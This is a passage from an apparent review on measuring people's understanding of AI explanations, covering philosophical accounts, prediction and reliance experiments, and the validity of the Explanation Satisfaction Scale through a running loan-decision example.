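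In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) set a more practical standard, under which an explanation succeeds if it leaves a person with a *coherent* mental model, meaning one that further observations do not contradict. A correct explanation helps, but they do not require correctness, because nobody can fully verify it for a complex system and people accept explanations from one another without such a guarantee. Ben's mental model is coherent until he meets someone with Anna's finances and five years in the job. He can then revise his rule and look for more contradictions, and Jacovi and colleagues treat this process as part of explaining.

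They let society or regulators decide how long to search for contradictions. The result depends heavily on that decision. Ben's explanation succeeds if the search stops after four ordinary applications, but not if it continues through the sixth row of the table.

All these comparisons are between a person's mental model and the system. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) instead defines a good explanation as one that fits the mental model of the person who receives it, and calls the problem ill-defined because the fit depends on the person, their goal and the circumstances. Like plausibility, this fit cannot measure understanding, because an explanation that mentioned only income and debt would fit Ben's mental model perfectly without correcting his mistake.

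### Grasping a true explanation

Philosophers of science have usually tied understanding to explanation. Carl Hempel, however, restricted scientific explanation to logical inference and, as *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts, considered "understanding" outside its domain. Later philosophers made understanding part of their accounts of explanation again. Michael Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of phenomena that people have to accept as independent, and Wesley Salmon argued that explanations increase it by showing how events fit into a network of causes.

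Hempel also required an explanation to be true, a requirement philosophers call *factivity*. Páez (2020) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that this applies both to what people want to explain and to the statements that explain it. One can deduce Anna's refusal from the bank's formula, its threshold and her three figures. Ben can deduce it too, since she earns 3,000 euros and owes 4,000. His deduction is valid, but one of his premises is false, so he has no explanation in Hempel's sense.

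Having a true explanation is not enough either, because a person could memorise it without being able to use it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives a sufficient condition: a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causes and can use and manipulate that information. Feeling that you understand does not count, because people routinely overrate how well they understand even everyday objects, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

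To measure this kind of understanding, researchers would ask people to explain the system, check their explanations against it, and then test whether they can apply those explanations to new cases. Carla would fail the second step despite her perfect predictions.

### Whether a false simplification can give understanding

If understanding requires truth, nobody may be able to understand a large neural network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes this dilemma, which the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz set out in 2022. Modern networks are so complex that people can comprehend them only through simplifications, and simplifications are partly false.

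Catherine Elgin and other *non-factivists* deny that understanding something requires a true account of it, and much of their evidence comes from physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they did not attract one another, although real molecules do. The van der Waals equation adds terms for these interactions and is more accurate, yet a student who learns the simpler law still seems to understand gases better. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks add that a model has to be intelligible to the people who use it. A model of an economy that included every cause would be accurate but too complex for a person to use.

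*Factivists* such as Insa Lawler accept that simplifications help people reach understanding, but don't count them as part of it. On this view, the student understands gases because she has learned something true, for example that attraction between molecules makes little difference under ordinary conditions. The false statement about the molecules only helped her learn this.

In AI, the dispute is about methods such as LIME that explain one model by building another. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, has the model classify each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The formula shows which features mattered most. Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) call such explanations "fool's gold". They argue that the reasons LIME gives may not be the actual reasons for the output, so people get a false impression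 of understanding.

Fleisher reconstructs their objection as an argument with three premises: the explanation computes a different function from the original model, it sometimes gives different outputs, and anything with both flaws is unlikely to provide much understanding. He accepts the first two premises. A simple formula that always gave the same outputs as the network could replace it. He rejects the third because the ideal gas law has both flaws and still helps us understand gases. LIME once showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its linear formula misrepresented how the network calculates, but the developers still learned something true and useful from it.

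Part of Fleisher's argument assumes that readers know which parts of a simplification are false. He argues that a scientist can set a value to zero to signal that it makes no important difference, and that LIME does the same when it greys out the unimportant regions of an image. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, so she isn't misled when the ideal gas law sets that attraction to zero, but a patient who looks at a partly greyed-out scan may well believe that the AI ignored the grey regions entirely. So whether a simplification misleads depends on the reader as well as the method.

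*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) summarises Emily Sullivan's work, which supports the non-factivists with a different argument. She compares neural networks to highly idealised scientific models, which can show how something could possibly happen. On her view, falsity does not by itself make a model useless for gaining knowledge. But her argument concerns what scientists can learn about the world from a network, whereas Anna wants to know about the bank's model itself. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* suggests that an explanation of a network's own behaviour may have to meet a stricter standard of truth.

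Páez argues that present AI explanations differ too much from scientific ones for philosophers' theories of explanation to apply to them, so it is a mistake to make understanding a model depend on first having a theory of AI explanations. According to the same 2026 paper, he also accepts that the truth requirement becomes doubtful when people understand something through idealisations.

Ben's rule shows how much of this dispute affects measurement. For applicants who earn between 2,500 and 3,500 euros and have been in their job for two years, the highest debt his rule allows is always within about 170 euros of the bank's real limit. If he offered it as a rule of thumb for those applicants, a non-factivist could say that he understood that part of the model. A factivist could nearly agree, because the limited rule is close to the truth. But Ben applies the rule to everyone. Researchers don't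 have to settle the philosophical question to find out whether a person thinks a rule holds for everyone or only for some applicants, because they can ask the person where it stops working.

### How people explain things to one another

Asking people for an explanation is hard because "why" questions usually contain an unstated comparison. Anna may want to know why the bank refused her instead of lending to her, and the largest reason is her debt. Or she may want to know why it refused her but lent to a neighbour with the same income and debt who has been in his job for six years. Her debt can't explain that difference, so the answer is how long each has been in their job. Sokol and Flach highlight people's preference for such *contrastive* statements. The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this insight from the social sciences to AI researchers in a widely used 2019 review.

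People also want explanations to be *selective*. A full account of Anna's refusal would include how the bank chose its weights and why she borrowed the money, and she probably doesn't want to hear all of it. Buschmeier and colleagues note that a long explanation can be annoying when a simple fact would do. An examiner who requires all three inputs in every answer may mark down people who sensibly pick the relevant one. The question should state the comparison, and the examiner should accept any answer that explains it.

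Explaining something to oneself also changes what one learns. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo (2010) studied people learning to sort objects into categories. Those who explained why an object belonged to its category were more likely to discover a pattern that covered all the objects than those who described the object. Citing the same work, Buschmeier and colleagues report that the effect of explaining depends on what people already know, which helps them identify patterns.

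A test that asks for explanations can therefore improve the understanding it is meant to measure. If an examiner asked Ben why an applicant with five years in the job got a loan, he might notice the missing input and predict better from then on. Researchers who want to know what the original explanation taught him should have him make his predictions first.

People also tend to explain machines as if they had minds. In a classic experiment that Jacovi and colleagues cite, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) found that people attribute human-like behaviour even to simple moving shapes. More recent work has found the same tendency among computer science students who study AI. Jacovi and colleagues call the categories that people use for behaviour *folk concepts* and illustrate them with a self-driving car that hits a wall. The car was going 50 km/h where the limit was 20, because debris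 on its camera made it misread a sign, and it then hit a bump that nobody could have seen. A person may understand this through three kinds of cause:

- The car represented the limit as 50 km/h, which is an *internal representation*.
- The sign and the debris are *representation causes*, since the car would have represented the limit differently without them.
- The bump is an *external cause*. It affected the crash but not what the car represented.

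Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide variety of explanation methods and found that each left out at least one part of such a story. Readers may then fill the gap with a guess. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, give an example in which an attribution map highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason an AI labelled him a young adult. The map doesn't show whether the AI responded to the whiteness of his teeth or to his smile.

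People's habit of treating machines as if they had minds also makes their spoken answers hard to score. Suppose Carla says that the bank doesn't trust people with debts. She may only mean that the formula subtracts points for debt, or she may think that the bank forms an opinion of each applicant, and that a warm letter from Anna's employer could change it. Asking her whether a letter would help shows which she meant, because the formula has no input for one.

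### How the definition decides which measure is valid

Suppose the bank compares two explanations of its model. One group of applicants gets the formula and the threshold, and another gets a hundred past applications with the bank's decisions. Nearly everyone in the formula group can state and explain the rule, but they make arithmetic mistakes and predict 75% of new decisions correctly. The examples group predicts 90% correctly, but hardly anyone in it can state the rule. Which explanation did people understand better?

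| What understanding means | What researchers would measure | Which explanation does better |
|---|---|---|
| Having the abilities one needs | The particular ability required | Examples for predicting, formula for explaining |
| Knowing how and knowing that | A task and a set of questions, scored separately | Examples for enabledness, formula for comprehension |
| A match with the system's outputs | Predictions across a representative range of inputs | Examples |
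| Grasping a true explanation | Stated reasons, checked against the system and applied to new cases | Formula |

The prediction test could be perfectly reliable and rank the examples first every time. It is also valid if understanding means matching the system's outputs, but if understanding means grasping a true explanation, the test misses half of what it should measure and gives the wrong ranking. Averaging scores for predictions and stated rules would produce a single ranking, but that ranking would depend on how much weight the researchers gave to each.

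Researchers therefore have to choose a definition before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one favours their own method. The purpose of the explanation often narrows the choice. If a bank wants to discourage hopeless applications, applicants need to be able to predict its decisions, and the examples would help them do that. If the bank has to tell Anna what part the model played in her refusal, its staff need to be able to explain the decision. A test of prediction alone, which Carla would pass, would not show whether they can.

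## Measuring understanding by what people can do

Behavioural tests give people a task and score what they do, instead of asking them whether they understood. Researchers mainly use the four tests below.

| Test | What the participant sees | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A new input | Whether the participant predicts the AI's output |
| Counterfactual simulation | An input, the AI's output and an altered version of the input | Whether the participant predicts the output for the altered version |
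| Error detection | An output that is sometimes wrong | Whether the participant notices or corrects the mistake |
| Joint performance | A decision to make, with the AI's advice | Whether the final decision is right |

Carla, who predicts the bank's decisions perfectly but states the wrong rule, would get full marks on the first two. She might do badly on the others, which also require her to know when the bank's model is wrong.

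### Predicting the AI's output

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation, participants see an input and its explanation, then predict the output. Many explanations reveal that output. Suppose a participant sees Anna's attribution, which adds up to −10, and knows that the average applicant scores 12. The participant can work out that Anna scored 2, too few points for a loan, and correctly predict a refusal, but has learned little that would help with the next applicant. LIME has the same problem when it displays the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point to three earlier studies that tested people on the same items that the explanations covered.

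They designed a procedure that avoids this:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the AI's outputs.
2. They predict the AI's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They return to the 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

gain = accuracy after explanations − accuracy before explanations

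Someone who gets 20 of 32 predictions right in the second step and 24 in the fourth improves from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

People can also predict an AI's outputs from what they already know, without using the explanation. One of the AI models in this experiment judged whether film reviews were positive, and it was right about 81% of the time. Participants who ignored the AI and judged every review correctly would have matched it on about four reviews in five. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that someone who always gave the true answer would match the AI only half the time. They also made participants predict every output, because an explanation that applies to only a few cases looks better than it is if people can skip the hard ones.

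A low score still doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are poor, because participants also have to remember what they learned from the examples, which some told the researchers was difficult. Replacing participants with a language model would avoid the memory problem, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations.

### Predicting the effect of a change

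In counterfactual simulation, Hase and Bansal showed participants an input, its correct answer, the AI's output and an altered version of the input. Participants predicted the output for the altered version, then predicted it again with an explanation of the original output. The alteration changed the AI's output in about half the cases, so always answering "no change" would score about 50%. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested having participants find a change themselves, which is closer to what Anna has to do. Hase and Bansal chose prediction because it is easier to run on a large scale.

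In one of their examples, the AI judged a film review containing the word "bittersweet" to be positive. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the output became negative. One explanation method, Anchor, gives conditions under which the AI will very probably produce the same output, and its only condition here was the word "bittersweet". A reader could infer that the word was enough for a positive output, but not what would happen without it. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right after people had seen explanations.

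The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. Two were LIME and Anchor. A *prototype* explanation showed the most similar known case, a *decision boundary* explanation showed step by step how to edit the input until the output changed, and the fifth combined the other four. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about film reviews and about whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the gains in percentage points, dividing the same predictions once by type of data and once by type of test, with statistically significant gains in bold.

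| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 gains are significant, and chance would produce about one even if no explanation worked. The experiment was also too small to rule out modest benefits, since the margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points.

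All five gains are positive in the counterfactual test, which might partly be an effect of practice. Participants answered the same questions twice, and Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but they had no group that repeated the test without them. (Practice seems to have mattered less in forward simulation, where the five gains average almost zero.) A control group would allow researchers to subtract the effect of practice:

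effect of the explanation = gain with explanations − gain from repeating the test without them

If accuracy rises from 63% to 71% in one group and from 63% to 68% in the other, the explanation accounts for only 3 points of the first group's 8-point gain.

The same participants rated how well each explanation showed why the AI "thought what it did". On the income data, they gave LIME 5.4 out of 7 and the combined explanation 5.1, although LIME raised their prediction accuracy by 11.3 points and the combined explanation raised it by 0.3. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly, but could not rule out a small relationship.

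### Noticing when the AI is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict an AI are better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All four versions predicted the same price for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour between these groups had to come from how the model was presented. A fifth group had no model.

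After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The researchers calculated two scores:

simulation error = distance between the participant's guess and the model's prediction

deviation = distance between the participant's own estimate and the model's prediction

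Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict 1.1 million dollars, learns that it predicts 1.2 million and then estimates that the apartment sold for 0.9 million. Their simulation error is 100,000 dollars and their deviation is 300,000. For ordinary apartments, a small deviation is usually sensible, because the model was more accurate than the participants. But the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high, so a large deviation on those meant that someone had corrected the mistake.

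People who saw the formula with two inputs were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, and people who saw a formula corrected its two mistakes less than people who didn't. A researcher who ran only the simulation test would have concluded that showing the formula helped.

The later experiments suggest why it didn't. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The formula had probably given people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

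Catching mistakes also takes knowledge of the subject. Carla can predict every refusal, but she can't recognise a wrongful one unless she knows which applicants would repay their loans. Disagreeing with a model isn't enough to show that someone can catch its mistakes, since a person who distrusts it will deviate from it whether it is right or wrong. Researchers therefore need to include both correct and incorrect outputs and score them separately.

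### Deciding with the AI's advice

When people use an AI to make decisions, the obvious measure is the share of their final decisions that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 16 used this measure. This measure alone does not show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed having people decide twice, first alone and then with the AI's advice. They exclude the cases where the first decision already agreed with the advice, because one cannot tell there whether people relied on the AI or on themselves. They then calculate two ratios:

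relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew when to follow the AI would score 1 on both.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications for which auditors have established the right decision. She gets 60 right on her own, and the AI gets 80 right. The table shows how many she gets right with only the AI's advice and with both the advice and an explanation.

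| First decision and advice | Applications | Right in the end, advice only | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Officer wrong, AI right | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Officer right, AI wrong | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 77 |

The explanation raises her accuracy from 73% to 77%. Her relative AI reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but her relative self-reliance falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Without the explanation, when she disagrees with the AI, she switches to its answer 50% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong, a difference of 30 points. With the explanation, she switches 80% and 70% of the time, a difference of 10 points. She has become worse at telling good advice from bad. Her accuracy has risen only because the AI was right in 30 of their 40 disagreements, and it would have reached 80% if she had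 always followed the AI.

Her new habit would hurt her if the AI got worse. If it were right in only 10 of the 40 disagreements, she would get 79% of decisions right without the explanation and 67% with it.

Schemmer and colleagues used the two ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw which words had influenced it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time.

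| | Advice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in AI reliance was barely statistically significant, and the fall in self-reliance was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. But their results are compatible with a fall in self-reliance of about 10 points, which would be as large as the rise in AI reliance. Participants also did only slightly better than chance before seeing any advice, which means many of the correct answers they kept were probably lucky guesses.

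Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for appropriate reliance, requiring the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. The loan officer would have to get more than 80 applications right.

Other experiments have found the same trade-off as in the loan officer's case. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw only which features mattered. But they were less likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from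 incorrect.

Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the two ratios, and another ten counted every case. By the second method, the loan officer followed correct advice 81% of the time before she saw explanations, because the count includes the 50 applications on which the AI only confirmed what she already thought. By the first method, it was 50%. (The other two experiments looked at whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.)

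Asking people to decide alone first may also change how they behave, which could be one reason participants in the third apartment experiment corrected more of the model's mistakes. A bank that shows its officers the advice and the application together should therefore not assume they will be as careful as participants who had to decide first. Questionnaires are not a good substitute either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI correlated only moderately (.425) with how often they followed it, and how often they followed it doesn't show how often they were right.

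### Whether explanations improve decisions on average

Individual experiments often disagree, so researchers have tried to combine their results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, summarises a 2022 analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that people with an AI and explanations performed better than people working alone, but no better than people with an AI and no explanations. Researchers who compare explanations only with unaided work could therefore credit the explanations with gains that came from the AI's advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis with the same null result and concludes that current explanations do little to promote appropriate reliance. According to Müller, a 2023 review by Fok and Weld also found no general improvement and suggested that explanations help only to the extent that they let people check whether the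 AI is right.

An average of zero can hide benefits in some situations and harm in others. Müller's own review of 68 studies of saliency maps for images divides them by task. In some studies, people had to work out something about the AI, such as what it would predict or whether it was biased. In others, they had to classify the image themselves with the AI's help. Saliency maps helped more often in the tasks about the AI, usually when the AI was wrong. In the classification tasks, they usually helped only when it was right. Null effects were common across the studies, and some maps made people perform worse. The method used to produce the map made surprisingly little difference.

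A saliency map that highlights the snow behind a husky may help explain this pattern. It helps someone trying to predict the AI's mistakes, because it shows that the AI is relying on the background. Someone who only wants to identify the animal would be better served by a map that highlighted its face. This is only one interpretation, however, and Müller included studies regardless of how well their experiments were designed.

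The more recent review by Raees and Papangelis lists explanations based on examples or features among the measures with no overall effect on appropriate reliance. Measures that made people think harder, such as requiring them to engage with a problem before accepting the advice, did better. However, the reviewers did not calculate an average effect. Also, 20 of their 22 studies tested people without expertise in the task, so the results may not apply to experienced loan officers.

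### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can also draw conclusions that go beyond an explanation, and none of the four tests is designed to detect this. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, call an explanation *leaky* when it leaves out something people need to know to interpret it correctly. Anna's attribution was leaky because it left out the fact that the −2 for years in job compared her with the average applicant.

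Xuan and colleagues first interviewed nine people about a model that decided whether to raise credit card limits. Everyone could read what the explanations showed, but four used the attribution to work out what would happen if an input increased, which it does not show. Seven thought that the inputs mentioned in a counterfactual explanation were the most important to the original decision. Getting several explanations at once did not reliably help, because people tended to stick with their favourite and took apparent agreement from the others as confirmation.

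The researchers then ran an online experiment in which 316 people each answered ten questions. The explanation contained the answer to four of them. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". One such question for Anna's attribution would be whether another year in her job would raise or lower her score. It would raise it, but nobody could know that from the attribution alone.

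Without further help, people who saw an attribution got 68% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 29% of the unanswerable ones. Another group saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one input changed, and recognised 16% of the unanswerable questions. Some participants may have avoided "cannot tell" because they assumed every question had an answer, so these figures could overstate the problem.

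The experiment also tested two chatbots. Both told people when a question went beyond the explanation, and one then gave another explanation that answered it. People used the chatbots before the test but not during it.

| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, attribution | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 50% | 34% |
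| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 66% | 61% |

The chatbot users who saw attributions also got more of the answerable questions right, so chatbot users cannot simply have learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Chatbot users spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot, so some of their advantage may come from extra practice. The comparison between the two chatbot groups is more informative because they spent about the same amount of time.

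A simulation test could miss these mistakes. Suppose someone sees −6 next to Anna's debt and concludes that paying some of it off would raise her score. They would predict the bank's decision correctly, but only because this model happens to work that way. In another model, paying off debt might make no difference until the applicant cleared all of it. Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend adding questions whose answer is "cannot tell" to existing tests of understanding and performance.

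### Whether only performance on the real task counts

Some researchers think prediction tests are themselves misleading. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction test with a real decision. In both, people saw 24 pictures of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One group predicted what the AI would decide, while the other made the decision themselves with the AI's advice.

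Everyone who received explanations saw two types, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the prediction task, people trusted and preferred the similar meals. In the real task, they trusted and preferred the list of ingredients, yet they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw the similar meals. A researcher who relied on people's preferences in the real task would have picked the explanation that made errors harder to spot.

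Buçinca and colleagues conclude that researchers should test people and AI together on real decisions. They argue that a prediction task forces people to study the AI, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and will often avoid the effort of studying it. This is a serious objection to relying on prediction tests alone. But the reversal they emphasise is in people's ratings, so it is stronger evidence against asking people what they prefer than against prediction tests.

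Their prediction task also had a weakness. Participants saw the true fat content of each meal, which kept differences in nutritional knowledge from affecting the results. But the AI was right about 18 of the 24 meals, so anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored 75%. A harder test, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, might have matched the real task better.

The main argument for real tasks is that they measure what the explanation is for. If loan officers with explanations make no fewer wrongful refusals, the bank has little reason to give them explanations for that purpose, even if the officers can predict the model well. But the bank would not know from this result what to change. The officers may not have read the explanations, or may have misunderstood them, or the explanations may have been incorrect. Or the officers may have understood the model but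 known too little about lending to see where it went wrong. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and prediction tests and "cannot tell" questions can help distinguish them.

Success on the real task is also ambiguous. The loan officer who got 77 applications right had learned to follow the AI more often. If the bank had checked only her accuracy, the explanation would have seemed to work.

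The real task also depends on who is reading the explanation. Loan officers use the bank's model to make decisions, but Anna wants to know what to change before she applies again, so her real task is predicting the effect of a change. An experiment on loan officers would not show whether she could do that, even if it used the same explanation.

Researchers can give the same people both kinds of test to learn whether an explanation helps and why. They should start with the real decisions, because a prediction test would make people study explanations they might otherwise have ignored.

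## Measuring understanding and trust by questionnaire

Most people can fill in a questionnaire about an explanation in a minute or two, whereas a loan officer needs hours to work through 100 old applications. The questionnaire usually contains statements such as "this explanation is satisfying", and people mark how strongly they agree with each. Researchers add up or average the answers. A high score shows that people feel they understand the AI or can trust it. Checking whether they are right takes other evidence, and questionnaire designers have collected little of it.

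### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a widely used questionnaire. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed it for the DARPA programme in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), and they define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The scale has eight statements, shortened in the table below, and each answer scores 1 to 5 points. The second column shows how Anna might respond after reading the correct attribution for her refused loan.

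| Statement | Anna's answer |
|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 5 |
| The explanation is satisfying | 4 |
| It has sufficient detail | 5 |
| It seems complete | 5 |
| It tells me how to use the model | 4 |
| It is useful to my goals | 5 |
| It shows me how accurate the model is | 1 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the model and when not to | 3 |

Anna gives the explanation 32 points out of 40, even though she wrongly believes that she loses a point for each year in her job. The bank could raise her total by adding a sentence about how often the model is right. She would then have a reason to give the last two statements more points, but would still be wrong about her years in the job.

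Hoffman and colleagues assume that good and satisfying explanations give users a better mental model of the AI, which in turn helps them trust it appropriately and perform well with it. They treat each of these steps as a hypothesis to test, and did not intend satisfaction to substitute for measures of mental models, trust or performance.

Even if the chain is right, satisfaction may be a poor guide to performance. Suppose satisfaction correlates at .5 with the quality of people's mental models, which correlates at .5 with performance. If satisfaction affects performance only through the mental model, and the relations are linear, satisfaction and performance will correlate at .5 × .5 = .25. Some evidence also contradicts links in the chain. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of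 it, much as Carla predicts the bank's decisions. In the apartment experiments, people who could predict the model best were worse at correcting its mistakes.

### How Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale

They began with nine statements and asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Most of the raters worked in computing or engineering, and only three called themselves psychologists. They did not ask ordinary users, so people who develop explanations were deciding what should satisfy users.

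Hoffman and colleagues summarised the answers with a *content validity ratio*, a measure that Charles Lawshe introduced in 1975:

content validity ratio = (raters who call the item essential − half of all raters) ÷ half of all raters

The ratio runs from −1 to +1. If 28 of 35 raters call a statement essential, its ratio is (28 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5 = 0.60. But Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" answers along with "essential" ones, which makes a high ratio much easier to reach. A statement that all 35 raters considered useful but not essential would get −1 by Lawshe's formula and +1 by theirs.

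Hoffman and colleagues report average ratios between 0.43 and 0.60 for different groups of raters, and cite 0.50 as the critical value. Researchers and people with doctorates averaged 0.43, below that value. Someone who circled answers at random would pick "essential" or "useful" two thirds of the time, for a ratio of 0.33, so 0.43 is not impressive. One statement, about irrelevant details, may have lowered the averages because many raters found it confusing. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it and recalculated, but do not report the new ratios.

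Next they checked whether the items were consistent with one another. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*, which depends on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*. If the answers to all the items are about equally spread out, it is roughly:

alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The scale's alpha was 0.86, which is high for eight items. With that alpha, the average correlation between items should be about 0.43. Hoffman and colleagues report 0.71, which would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the figures may be a misprint. They also do not say whose answers they used. A high alpha would not show that the scale measures understanding, because eight differently worded questions about whether people like an explanation would also produce one.

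In the last test, eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The raters came from the institute where two of the scale's four developers worked. Experts had written a good version of each explanation. The study's researchers wrote the bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.

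The published scale cannot produce an average of 42.75, because its eight statements are worth at most 5 points each, or 40 in total. The volunteers must have used a longer version or one with more points per answer. Hoffman and colleagues also report F(1, 6) = .455 with p < .08, where F compares the difference between the groups with the random scatter. But an F of .455 would give a p of about .53, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. They probably misplaced the decimal point, since an F of 4.55 would give a p of about .077, which still misses the usual threshold of .05.

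The difference between the averages is large, and eight people are too few to expect a significant result unless the effect is enormous. But the test was also easy. A questionnaire that can detect a sparse explanation with irrelevant details may still miss a fluent explanation that is wrong. The bad explanation of hurricane forecasts, that computers look up the paths of earlier storms, comes close to being such a case because it sounds reasonable. Hoffman and colleagues do not report separate ratings for it.

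They concluded that the scale is valid. They had shown that experts mostly considered its items at least useful, that the items were consistent, and that eight people probably preferred good explanations to bad ones. But they had not compared anyone's score with a test of that person's understanding.

Hoffman and colleagues did not regard their methods as final. A journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), again gives the scales in enough detail for other teams to use, but those teams often change them. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes the scale as having seven items and five answer options, but numbers the options from 0 to 5, which gives six. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses eight items but rewords them to refer to a "trained model". Small changes in wording may be harmless, but evidence for one version does not necessarily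 support another.

### When satisfaction, trust and understandability are the same score

Hoffman and colleagues called their comparison of good and bad explanations a test of discriminant validity, but it did not check whether satisfaction was distinct from other constructs. If people who like an explanation also report that they understand it, trust it and decide better with it, questionnaires on these four things may all be measuring one general impression.

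This seems to have happened in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, the study of fake product reviews whose six scales overlapped so heavily. The 166 participants each compared two kinds of explanation for six reviews. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a written account by a language model. The researchers checked whether the scales were distinct with the *Fornell–Larcker criterion*, which works in three steps:

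1. For each scale, calculate how much of the variation in its items the underlying construct accounts for, on average.
2. Take the square root, to make the figure comparable with a correlation.
3. Compare it with the construct's correlations with the other constructs. If any of those is higher, the scale fails.

For satisfaction, the first figure was .75 and its square root was .87. Satisfaction correlated with understandability at .99, so it had more in common with understandability than with its own items. The table shows the correlations for five of the six constructs, with the square roots in bold.

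| | Satisfaction | Understandability | Trust | Decision support | Mental effort |
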